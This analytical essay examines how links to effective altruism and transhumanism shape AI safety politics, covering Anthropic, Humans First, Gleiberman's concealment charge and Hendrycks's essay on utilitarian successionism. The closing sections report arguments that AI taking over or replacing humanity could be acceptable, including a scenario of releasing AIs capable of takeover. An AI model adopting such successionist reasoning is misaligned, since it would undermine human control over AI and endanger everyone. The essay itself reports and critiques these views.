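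The issues in the campaign also matter, because a voter who punished a candidate over electricity bills was not endorsing Yudkowsky's arguments. AI safety groups may gain from that anger, and some have found new allies through it. The Philadelphia Inquirer mentions a declaration of AI policy priorities endorsed by Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader, among others. But these allies don't necessarily share the fear of extinction, and they may want different laws when the new Congress starts writing them.

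### A European objection

Some opposition comes from people who want more regulation, including AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group based in Berlin and Zurich. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the group's position. The group says it takes long-term risks from AI seriously and accepts that future people matter, but it rejects the way longtermists and effective altruists reason about those risks.

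Their first complaint is that if everyone assumes superintelligence is coming, the only remaining question is how to make it safe, and voters and legislators never get to ask whether they want companies to build it. Many safety advocates, including those who want a pause, now ask that question, so the objection applies better to AI companies than to the whole field.

The second complaint is about arithmetic. A longtermist might reason that if the future could hold 10¹⁶ people, then cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives. That is more than the number of people alive today, so by this reasoning it outweighs any present injustice. Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in such sums are personal judgements, unlike the observed frequencies of coin tosses, and that dignity and human rights can't be outweighed by a large enough benefit elsewhere.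 They also suggest that people who work this way overlook slower routes to disaster, for example when rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat.

This is a serious argument against longtermism, but the case for AI safety doesn't depend on longtermism. The typical AI researcher in the AI Impacts surveys gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Anyone who takes that figure at face value can ignore future generations and still expect 0.05 × 8 billion = 400 million deaths among people alive now. Loi and colleagues would still question where the 5% came from, but this calculation doesn't rely on the enormous numbers that outweigh every other concern.

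Finally, they object to money and influence. They mention that Open Philanthropy has put $336 million into safety research, and that one of its fellows joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Schumer chose Heinrich to help lead the Senate's work on AI. They argue that companies find extinction a convenient risk to discuss because it doesn't threaten their profits. On their account, the business carries on if the AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't.

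Loi and colleagues also thought longtermism and EA fitted well with political activity around the Trump administration. But two months after they published this, Trump's AI adviser accused EA donors of a $1 billion propaganda campaign. In an endnote, Loi and colleagues treat Andreessen's manifesto as sharing longtermism's hopes for the future, but with more optimism. At least in this case, links to EA and to techno-optimists did similar damage because the critics saw both movements as versions of one Silicon Valley outlook.

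### Cause or weapon

If the association itself turns people against safety policy, we would expect people who would otherwise support regulation to hold it against the field. If it is mainly a convenient way to attack safety policy, we would expect the critics to be people who already opposed regulation, and their complaints to change to suit their purposes.

| Accuser | What they wanted | What they said about the association |
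|---|---|---|
| Critics in Politico's story, 2023 | Immediate rules for technology companies | It distracts Congress from those rules |
| House Science Committee members, 2023 | Transparency and open competition for grants | Nothing, as far as was reported; they criticised NIST's procedure |
| Unnamed sources on NIST staff, 2024 | Unclear | It could compromise scientific objectivity |
| Cruz, 2024 | Less regulation | It serves AI companies and censorship |
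| Sacks, 2025 | Less regulation | It pays for public distrust of AI |
| AlgorithmWatch, 2025 | More regulation of present harms | It serves Silicon Valley |
| Pentagon officials, 2026 | Faster development | It is dystopian and un-American |

Cruz, Sacks and the Pentagon officials fit the weapon explanation well. They wanted less regulation or faster progress regardless of who was asking for caution, and they disagree about what is wrong with effective altruists. Cruz connected effective altruists with large AI companies that would profit from regulation, while Sacks accused them of turning the public against the industry's products. Opponents of regulation have also attacked people outside the movement, as Thiel reportedly did with the Pope.

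The critics in Politico's story and AlgorithmWatch favour regulation, so the association with effective altruism (EA) seems to be a real reason for their distrust, though they mostly object to the movement's money and priorities, not its name. A safety group that wanted their support would have to find other funders, or work on bias and workers' rights as well as extinction. If it publicly left EA but kept the same donors, they would probably see that as concealment.

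The EA label can lose safety advocates votes even when the opponents who use it against them are insincere. In a hypothetical Senate of 100, 40 senators would support a safety bill whatever happened and 40 would oppose it. The other 20 are undecided and would split 12 to 8 in favour, so the bill would pass 52 to 48. If the EA label turned just three of those 12 against the bill, it would fail 49 to 51. Neither a national poll nor an election result would show that three senators had changed their minds, or why.

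The undecided votes are likely to include Republicans. Some conservatives already want limits on AI, and Weigel reports that all but one Republican senator joined the Democrats in 2025 to oppose a ban on state regulation. The Republicans gave their own reasons for distrusting the industry, such as child safety, jobs and states' rights. Claims that safety policy is a project of left-leaning billionaires could make it harder for them to vote with Democrats, and Forlini reports that some people fear the attacks will end this bipartisan agreement.

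Safety advocates' spending may add to the problem. Merve Hickok, who leads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the large sums going to the opposing camps have polarised the field, and policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it. Her group works on fairness and accountability, and competes with safety groups for the same officials' attention. But if she is right, a wavering Republican senator has to worry about which side a safety bill belongs to as well as whether it is a good idea.

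## What happens when an organisation plays down its links?

Opponents can only use an association they know about, so an organisation may be tempted to make its own less visible. It can leave the movement, giving up the memberships, funders or shared staff that linked them. It can also keep the link without mentioning it, or deny that the link exists. Leaving is not dishonest, and keeping quiet may not be either, since nobody gives their whole history in every interview, though critics often treat all three as the same offence.

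Keeping quiet about a link and denying it also affect reputation differently. Suppose an organisation loses 5 points of an audience's trust by openly admitting a link. If it says nothing, it loses 8 points only if someone exposes the link. If it denies the link and someone exposes it, it loses 20. On average, keeping quiet then loses less trust than admission if the chance of exposure is below 5 ÷ 8, or about 63%. Denial loses less than admission only if that chance is below 5 ÷ 20, or 25%. These figures are invented, but an organisation that journalists write about every week should expect exposure, so it would lose the least trust by admitting the link.

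Most of the evidence concerns links to effective altruism (EA). The exception is an argument that EA itself was hiding transhumanism.

### Anthropic and the "outdated term"

In a March 2025 *Wired* profile of Anthropic by Steven Levy, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, said she was no expert on effective altruism and didn't identify with the terminology. Her impression was that "it's a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's Claude models, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

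The article gave counter-evidence alongside the quotations. Amodei's husband is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy. Fortune (2025) had reported in February that Anthropic "quietly hired" him in January to help with safety strategy. Askell was once married to William MacAskill, one of EA's founders.

Effective altruists soon compiled a longer list of links online. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign an EA organisation's pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had shared a house with Karnofsky and Paul Christiano while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, three of the movement's largest funders, had all been early investors in the company.

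The remarks to *Wired* fall somewhere between silence and denial. Amodei was describing how she saw herself, and Askell acknowledged that some colleagues were effective altruists. But a reader who knew nothing else would have wrongly concluded that the connection was slight.

Some people defended them. An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist thought the quotations were misleading on their own, but said that anyone would struggle to look good when a journalist is searching their past statements for hypocrisy. Others pointed to the common advice to keep your identity small, so that you don't have to defend everything done under a label. A later press profile said that the Amodeis had never publicly embraced the EA label, and in it Daniela Amodei compared her position to sharing some views with a political ideology without having a political affiliation. Critics had by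 then found her 2017 wedding web page, on which the couple said they were "excited about effective altruism", though several people thought using it was unfair.

The comparison with politics reasonably describes someone who shares a movement's principles but doesn't belong to it. Making it also means conceding the overlap that the first answer had played down. One effective altruist suspected that Anthropic changed its line because people had laughed at the old one.

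The clearest damage was among people who wished the company well. The person who compiled the list of links wrote that the evasion made them less confident that Anthropic would be honest when the stakes were higher. Another complained that organisations which take staff and money from the movement without saying so give other people less reason to support the movement.

There is also a financial reason to disclose the link. One participant in the discussion guessed that people close to EA owned $5 billion to $30 billion of Anthropic's shares, or more. Another pointed out that this gives the movement a conflict of interest when it comments on Anthropic, its competitors or the laws that affect them. A policymaker who hears an EA-funded group recommend a rule that would benefit Anthropic needs to know about those shares. Hiding the link would therefore harm the policymaker even if nobody ever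 found out.

Anthropic's opponents continued to bring up its links to EA. In February 2026, Orlowski wrote in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots* that a newspaper profile of Askell had revealed an EA influence that was "previously kept well hidden", although *Wired* had reported the connection eleven months earlier. So the remarks didn't rid Anthropic of the EA label, but there is little evidence that they made the attacks worse. In *Anthropic Against Itself*, Leicht describes growing political criticism of the company in late 2025 and attributes it mainly to other causes, such as Anthropic's support for a Californian transparency law and its distance from the Trump administration.

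Leicht does identify a related problem at Anthropic, which wants people to accept its reports on AI's dangers as neutral but also campaigns for particular laws. Opponents of those laws will suspect that the company publishes its most alarming findings to help the campaign, whether or not it does. In Leicht's view, an organisation that plays different roles in different settings invites mistrust of everything it says later.

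### Humans First

Humans First, a campaign group that wants the government to regulate AI, changed how it presents itself much more thoroughly. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, and traces the early funding to Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 the group held a meeting of a few dozen New Yorkers in a church hall. Joe Allen, an associate of Steve Bannon, represented Trump's supporters, and one of the organisers had become known through the Sunrise Movement, which opposed Trump.

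Exactly a month later the group announced it now consisted of "grassroots conservatives" who wanted an "America First AI policy". Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right worked too differently. On 18 May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release.

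Jordan Schachtel, who publishes the newsletter The Dossier, argued that someone had packaged a regulatory programme to appeal to conservatives. He wrote that you can't change the ideology of an authentic movement, but "you can change the wrapper on ...". David Sacks, who had already accused EA billionaires of paying for public distrust of AI, shared Schachtel's article and dismissed Humans First as a "censorship power play".

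Kremer denied that the group was a front. She said it had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined, that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, and that Humans First had taken none of his money. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults harm themselves. Nothing in the Washington Examiner's account contradicts her. Her case differs from Anthropic's because she was denying a present link, apparently truthfully, and had no past of her own in the movement to explain. But "grassroots conservatives" describes the new membership and leaves out how the group began, which gave Schachtel something to reveal.

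Once opponents suspect an organisation of hiding its links, they can mistake honest changes for more concealment. The Bull Moose Project, the conservative group that has tracked EA money, claims that the movement hired Republican-connected lobbyists "to provide them cover". On that view, every conservative who joins a safety campaign is further evidence of concealment. One member of Humans First, who is both a conservative and an effective altruist, was angry at Sacks's description and asked other effective altruists how to respond. Sacks would presumably see that member as proof of the connection, but the same person is also evidence that the group includes real conservatives.

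The new identity may still have helped with its intended audience. More than 60 people loyal to Trump signed a request for stricter regulation, and many of them might not have signed it for a group led by a former Sunrise activist. It isn't clear how many knew the group's origins or would have cared.

### Did effective altruism hide transhumanism?

Mollie Gleiberman made the most detailed accusation of concealment while she was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp. She argues in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’* (2023) that EA always had two versions. The public version asked people to donate to charities proven to help the world's poorest people. The version for committed members focused on AI and extinction, and pursued what she calls the transhumanist agenda of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others.

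She spent four years reading what effective altruists wrote online, without taking part, and analysed 4,836 texts. Of these, 1,197 came from three forums where members talked mostly to each other. She didn't interview anyone, because she expected members to be less candid with a researcher than with each other.

In her account, vague phrases made it possible to run both versions under one name:

| Phrase | What newcomers hear | What committed members mean |
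|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live, including in the far future |
| Openness to unusual ideas | Deworming pills may do more for schools than books | Preventing an AI catastrophe may do more good than any poverty charity |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates of expected value based on personal judgement |

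Both versions use the same words, so a newcomer who agrees with the public one can move towards the other in small steps. Gleiberman calls this a "credibility bridge". The Centre for Effective Altruism itself described recruitment as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small core at the bottom.

Some of her evidence is biographical. Toby Ord, who co-founded the movement's first pledge organisation, was working with Bostrom by 2004 and was a researcher at Bostrom's institute when he had the idea for the organisation. Bostrom helped design its first logo. Pablo Stafforini, another early figure, had founded the Argentine chapter of the World Transhumanist Association in 2003.

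The remaining evidence is what members wrote. In 2011 a leader of the pledge organisation, writing under a pseudonym, advised a sister project to "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the rest of EA mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". In 2015 the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported work on AI risk, agreed that its advocates should be "kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". Jan Kulveit, who ran a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers, was happy with the focus on the far future but uneasy that the movement's communications somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

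These quotations show that influential people recommended putting poverty first in public, but not how common the practice was, because Gleiberman deliberately gave priority to posts about outreach and communication, where such advice would turn up. Some of the people she quotes objected to the practice, so this looks more like a dispute within a movement than an agreed plan. Ozy Brennan, for example, complained in 2017 that people who donated only to MIRI were writing introductions full of poverty examples, and told effective altruists to say what they really thought.

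The agenda was also poorly concealed. Gleiberman herself says it was "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill wrote on an open forum in 2012 that new members often began with poverty or animals and were then persuaded about existential risk. Peter Singer's popular 2015 book ended with a chapter that discussed Bostrom's and MIRI's arguments.

One reply to the accusation is that the idea itself is ambiguous. People who want to do the most good may end up funding malaria nets if they think nobody can predictably influence the far future, or working on AI if they think people can. The columnist Freddie deBoer has argued that such a broad goal is banal, because everyone who sincerely tries to be charitable shares it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Alexander replied by comparing them to alcoholics, many of whom want to stop drinking in principle, though only some join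 Alcoholics Anonymous.

Some members also say they changed their minds honestly. One told fellow members that it took several years to come round to existential risk and that "I never felt duped or bait-and-switched". Others did feel misled, and by 2019 a guide for local groups advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes so that nobody would feel tricked. Gleiberman accepts that effective altruists sincerely believe they are doing good. Nirit Weiss-Blatt goes further in a popular version of Gleiberman's argument, Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, saying the founders planned from the first day to mislead donors.

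The funding is harder to interpret. GiveWell reports that Open Philanthropy, under its new name, has renewed its support and expects to give substantially more, so the poverty work is real. But Gleiberman quotes members who valued donations to poverty charities partly for the credibility they brought, so she could say she would expect the funding to continue. Still, these donations would be a poor way to hide an interest in AI, because the funder now publishes its AI grants and critics add them up.

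Gleiberman is probably right about committed members' priorities. A reader commenting on *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism* (Pablo, 2023) concluded from surveys that most highly engaged members ranked global catastrophes and the long-term future first. Gleiberman's case for calling this transhumanism is weaker. Ord's work with Bostrom shows an interest in human extinction, and people can want to prevent extinction without supporting mind uploading.

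A philosophical version of the accusation doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Philosophers call a moral view esoteric if, by its own standards, people do best not to spread it openly. Sebo (2024) thinks effective altruism is partly esoteric, because people often do the most good by pursuing a nearer aim instead of thinking about the ultimate one. A doctor who concentrates on her patient does this without deceiving anyone. But people who judge statements by their consequences can also persuade themselves to mislead an audience for its own good, and outsiders know this. An effective altruist caught being evasive may therefore lose more trust than another person would.

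### Dropping the name without an argument

Most people who distance themselves from effective altruism do so quietly. Some who once called themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and one member wrote that the change was like a tidal wave. University groups have turned into AI safety groups, and 80,000 Hours has made AI its strategic focus.

Some of these people really have left, because they care about AI and have lost interest in the movement's other causes. Others want allies who might be put off by a niche philosophy. The member who described the tidal wave didn't object to either, but thought it a mistake to disparage EA. Informed people will trace certain ideas about AI safety back to the movement anyway, so a researcher who disparages it makes the work look bad too.

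The same member worried that the message was softening along with the name. In one popular introductory course, the most accessible reading on risk covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophe, and the member had met people who finished the course apparently unaware that anyone feared extinction. *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* describes people who say something weaker than they believe because the full claim lies outside the range of acceptable opinion. They hope to shift that range and say the rest later, but the member's experience, though only one person's, illustrates the danger that their audience may only ever learn the weaker claim.

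The movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, also changed its name in November 2025, but said that its mission was unchanged (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains that the organisation had mostly managed the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, but now worked with many donors. For example, its fund to reduce lead poisoning had raised over $125 million from a dozen partners, and its fund for faster economic growth had over $120 million. People also kept confusing the organisation with better-known ones, including OpenAI and the Open Society Foundations. And "open" no longer fitted, because staff no longer published notes on nearly every conversation with an expert.

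None of the stated reasons concerns effective altruism. The bad publicity may have contributed, but the leadership began seriously discussing the name in February 2025, nine months before Sacks made his $1 billion accusation, and the explanation about donors is plausible by itself. The organisation was also open about its past. It announced both names together and said it would continue to work with Moskovitz and Tuna. MIRI had also cited confusion with another organisation as a reason for changing its name.

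Critics still follow the funder under its new name. InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks political donors, gives Coefficient Giving's former name in the first sentence of its entry. It also points out that the announcement of the new name didn't mention Open Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that Tuna had formed the year before. A renaming gives such critics a reason to look for what the announcement left out.

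### The case for staying

MacAskill argued in a 2025 essay that effective altruists should stop treating their movement as something that AI safety has outgrown. He thinks that after Bankman-Fried's fraud many of them adopted a "PR mentality", asking what was good for the brand before asking what was true. In his view this failed even as public relations, since years of effort produced little except a duller movement that more people expected to disappear.

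He also thinks EA has lost any chance of universal approval. The left dislikes its billionaires, the right dislikes the AI regulation its members supported, and much of the technology industry blames EA for OpenAI's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. If a movement is controversial whatever it does, a little more controversy does it little harm. This argument is less persuasive for an individual researcher, who, unlike the movement, might escape its reputation by leaving.

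MacAskill's main argument concerns subjects that few people study, including the welfare of AI systems, the use of AI to seize political power, and the governance of space. He thinks these subjects suit people who take strange arguments seriously, compare problems by scale and change their minds quickly. If such people drift away, he expects the remaining discussion to get worse, which would give the next person less reason to join.

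MacAskill makes a similar claim about AI safety, quoting a list of prominent researchers who are effective altruists or close to the movement. As an example of the personal sacrifices good work sometimes takes, he mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave up a large fraction of his family's wealth so that he could speak freely. Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers on the list, had told MacAskill that common intellectual ground made it easier for safety researchers to work together. The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because EA funded much of the field for a decade. Most successful researchers would have had some contact with the movement even if its way of thinking had added nothing.

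MacAskill's own description of the field also suggests that technical safety would survive the loss. He says training programmes are growing fast and mentions starting packages of around $1 million a year, including shares. His argument about recruits is stronger for the neglected subjects, which have few jobs and hardly any training programmes.

He expects hundreds of people who have grown rich from AI companies to give away billions of dollars, and thinks there will be a shortage of good ideas for using the money. A group that leaves the movement might still get grants, but it would have less say in discussions about how to spend the money. He co-founded the movement, so he has a personal interest in its survival.

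Leaving a movement can also change an organisation's goals. Suppose a safety group tries to look more conventional by hiring policy experts who have no particular fear of extinction. Some of the staff who care most about extinction resign in response, which makes the next decision of this kind easier. After a few rounds, the group has the influence it was seeking but no longer wants to use it for the original purpose. Effective altruists have described this risk without naming a group to which it has happened.

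### Would leaving a transhumanist circle cost as much?

Much of the case for staying depends on what EA provides, and transhumanist circles provide less of it today.

| Possible loss | Leaving effective altruism | Leaving a transhumanist circle |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | Large for neglected subjects, smaller for technical safety | Small now, though larger in the 2000s |
| Money | Potentially very large | Small, apart from a few rich individuals |
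| Shared norms | Substantial | Slight, since transhumanists disagree about AI |
| Willingness to consider strange ideas | Substantial | Substantial, if the subjects go too |
| Trust, if someone exposes a denial | Substantial | Substantial |

In 2000, a researcher who left the Extropians list and its offshoots would have lost most of the available colleagues. Safety researchers now have their own conferences, employers and training programmes. But a group that refused to deal with anyone who holds transhumanist hopes would still lose a few important donors, such as Vitalik Buterin.

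A researcher can stop attending transhumanist events without losing much. But several of the subjects MacAskill wants people to study, such as minds that run on computers and the settlement of space, were transhumanist subjects first. An organisation that avoids everything that sounds transhumanist will probably avoid those too, including the parts that bear on safety.

Denying a link does the same harm whichever movement it concerns. Much of the transhumanist past is on public record, including in mailing-list archives and conference programmes, and Torres already accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding a transhumanist agenda. During the argument over Anthropic, one effective altruist advised people who had left EA to admit that they used to belong and preferably explain what had changed, and former transhumanists could do the same.

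## Is the quarrel about reputation or about humanity's future?

Someone who leaves a movement because politicians dislike it might return if its reputation improved, but someone who thinks its members could let humanity die out would not. Dan Hendrycks, who co-founded the Center for AI Safety, makes the second kind of objection in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026). He argues that utilitarians inside AI companies, many of them connected with effective altruism (EA), endanger humanity because of what they believe.

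Hendrycks fears successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity or take over its future. He thinks people in Silicon Valley reach it by two routes. Accelerationists, including members of e/acc, value intelligence and complexity for their own sake, and expect the most capable beings to inherit the world. Hendrycks counts Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, among them, and quotes him saying "we should not resist succession". Utilitarians value wellbeing, and might prefer AIs to people if AIs turned out to be happier. Hendrycks considers the utilitarians more dangerous, because they have more influence and their reasons sound kind.

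Some successionists say openly that they want AI to replace humanity. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that when Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to be a tool, Faggella called him brave and said this was "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

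*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation for successionism's appeal. Thinking about the danger from AI is painful, and successionism eases the pain by presenting humanity's replacement as heroic, desirable or inevitable. That might explain why the idea spreads, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks is mainly concerned with total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, counting pleasure minus suffering across all sentient beings. His argument has six steps:

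1. Total utilitarians are impartial between species, so they care how much wellbeing there is and not whose it is.
2. AIs may become sentient, and their wellbeing would then count as much as an equal amount of human wellbeing.
3. AIs might get far more pleasure than people from the same energy, and there could be far more of them.
4. Total wellbeing would then be highest if AIs got nearly all the resources, even if people went without.
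5. Many of the people who shape AI at the leading companies hold or lean towards this moral theory.
6. They may one day have to choose between securing human survival and keeping open the chance of a vast, happy AI population, and some would risk extinction.

Philosophers have long used a creature called the "utility monster" as an objection to utilitarianism. It gets so much pleasure from any resource that utilitarians ought to give it everything. Hendrycks thinks sentient AIs could make the monster real. He cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom call such beings "super-beneficiaries" and describe a compromise that gives them 99.99% of resources and leaves people 0.01%.

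The compromise doesn't reassure him because a utilitarian who loses almost nothing by sparing humanity would also lose almost nothing if the arrangement broke down and humanity disappeared. Suppose AIs get 1,000 units of wellbeing from resources that would give people 1 unit. If AIs receive everything, the total is 1,000. If people keep 0.01%, it is about 999.9.

Matthew Barnett has made part of the argument Hendrycks describes, on utilitarian grounds. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he points out that most existential disasters would destroy civilisation, whereas AIs that killed everyone could go on to build their own. Human extinction would not necessarily mean the loss of all future value, so he thinks utilitarians have less reason to delay AI than people usually suppose.

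Hendrycks's example of a real dilemma is a democratic vote to limit AI's power and keep people in control of society. A utilitarian who thought AIs would govern better might regard the vote as "lock-in", a permanent loss of a much better future, and release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks quotes Matthew Adelstein, who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are likelier than people to answer moral questions correctly. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who has written that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover. Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI rule with rule by one person. Many people who dislike both would find that a hard choice.

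There is little evidence that such people are common. Hendrycks relies on Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AIs would be morally superior, and about another 5% because AIs would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates for a whole profession, and they don't show how many effective altruists agree, or how many of those who agree have jobs in which they could act on that view.

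Hendrycks's evidence about the leading companies is personal ties, including the marriages and the shared house that link Anthropic's staff to EA's founders. He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Inferring what they would do in a crisis from whom they once lived with is no more reliable than inferring a researcher's beliefs from their presence on the Extropians mailing list.

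### What utilitarians say back

Effective altruists answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion that began when one of them recommended the essay as a fair and well-informed criticism. One participant said Hendrycks gave the impression that effective altruists would be happy to see people replaced, when they are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. The participant also argued that a utilitarian can want people to stay in control, because AIs might feel nothing, mostly suffer, or fail to create a flourishing future.

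Doubt about AI sentience protects people less than this suggests. With the figures above, a 1% chance that AIs are sentient and happy makes a universe of AIs worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units on average, ten times as much as a universe of people. The possibility that AIs would suffer is a better reason for caution, because suffering counts as a loss. If misery is as likely as happiness, the average falls to zero.

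Another participant replied that anyone who wants a universe of flourishing AIs still has to solve the alignment problem first, since a superintelligence with arbitrary goals would pursue those goals rather than anyone's wellbeing. This gives a utilitarian a reason to wait. Suppose a flourishing AI civilisation is worth 1,000, a future with only people is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If building superintelligence now has a 10% chance of success, it is worth 100 on average. If fifty years of safety research would raise that chance to 50%, waiting is worth about 500.

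The calculation changes if the utilitarian expects people to use those fifty years to permanently ban superintelligence. If the chance that they eventually go ahead is below about 20%, the gamble today looks better, because 0.2 × 500 is only 100. So Hendrycks's fear applies mainly to utilitarians who expect a permanent ban or who think, like Barnett, that even a failed attempt would leave something valuable behind, and hardly to those who trust future generations to decide well.

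The philosophical reply is that Hendrycks assumes impartiality must be wrong because he dislikes where it leads. One participant remarked that slave owners would also have disliked where it led. That is a fair objection to his ethics, but it doesn't answer his political argument. Everyone would bear the risk, and he thinks the vast majority of people reject the theory, so a small group has no right to take the risk on their behalf. A committed utilitarian could accept that argument and still think the theory true.

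As an alternative, Hendrycks proposes "Eigenism", the view that you should weight your concern for others by how closely you are connected to them. It allows parents to put their own children first. Critics in the discussion worried that it might also justify favouring one's own sex or race, and one said a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The theory may not even rule out favouring AIs over humans, because people who talk to an AI companion every day could become more closely connected to it than to most of humanity.

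His practical proposal is more worrying. He thinks that once AI can do most AI research by itself, companies will depend less on particular employees, and the US government could then block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats". He doesn't say how officials would identify a utilitarian. A government that screened researchers for their moral philosophy could easily start screening for other beliefs.

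People who want less regulation can make the same charge. Five days after Hendrycks's essay, Shyam Sankar, an executive at the software company Palantir, published *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026). He complained that effective altruists see no reason why one country or one species should take precedence, and concluded that they were trying to restrict Americans' access to AI. Sankar thinks the warnings are too suspect to heed because of the same beliefs that lead Hendrycks to consider the companies too dangerous to trust.

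### Money and the willingness to hand over

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement had become both too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to the AIs they build. Williams concluded that humanists should take the lead instead.

The share sale makes the first complaint easy to understand. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so a 1% stake was worth $15 billion. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) had predicted that billions of dollars would flow to EA as a result. If a movement's donors held, say, $20 billion in shares and a halt to AI development halved the share price, its charities would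 lose $10 billion.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is in this position, acknowledged the problem in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave the company or see its shares lose value, but recognised "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". A reader asked why he would take shares at all. The reader thought that if Carlsmith's job is to judge Claude's character, he ought to make sure an unfavourable judgement wouldn't cost him a fortune.

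But EA donors have also funded many of the groups that want to stop or slow AI, which is why David Sacks attacked them. Shareholders in a listed company can eventually sell, so the public offering could weaken the tie or strengthen it. Whether they sell will be better evidence than anyone's stated intentions.

Selling shares would not address the second complaint, because people may want humans to stay in charge or want to hand control to AIs whether or not they own Anthropic stock. Effective altruists are visibly divided on this question. William MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* recommends work on several neglected subjects. Work on AI welfare might lead to giving AIs more consideration, while work on the concentration of human power is partly about keeping control in many hands.

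A commenter on *Alignment and succession* accepts that many forms of successionism are obviously bad and that people should think very carefully before making irreversible changes, but objects to ruling out every possible form now. Someone can hold that view and still vote against any handover in their own lifetime. But the view will sound evasive to a voter who wants to know whether the people building AI are on humanity's side.

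### The dispute over Anthropic's staff

That question reached the news six days after the share sale. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, and "some employees" could mean a few people or half the company.

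Mills also collected public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI and that AIs might one day direct human researchers. In "Machines of Loving Grace" he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

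Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes handing government over to AI but thinks automating tasks such as driving or designing cancer drugs is often desirable and will save many lives.

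Nothing Mills quotes from Amodei amounts to wanting AI to replace people, and most of it concerns tasks. The imagined economy is harder to classify. An AI that designs a cancer drug is doing a task. One that decides which patients get the drug first is also doing a task, but it has begun to govern, and one that distributes most of a society's income governs much more. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post didn't address his earlier remarks.

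The company's statement also doesn't address everything Axios reported. Training Claude to accept oversight is a policy about how a model behaves today, while Axios reported what some employees hope for later. Both accounts could be accurate, and Axios stood by its story.

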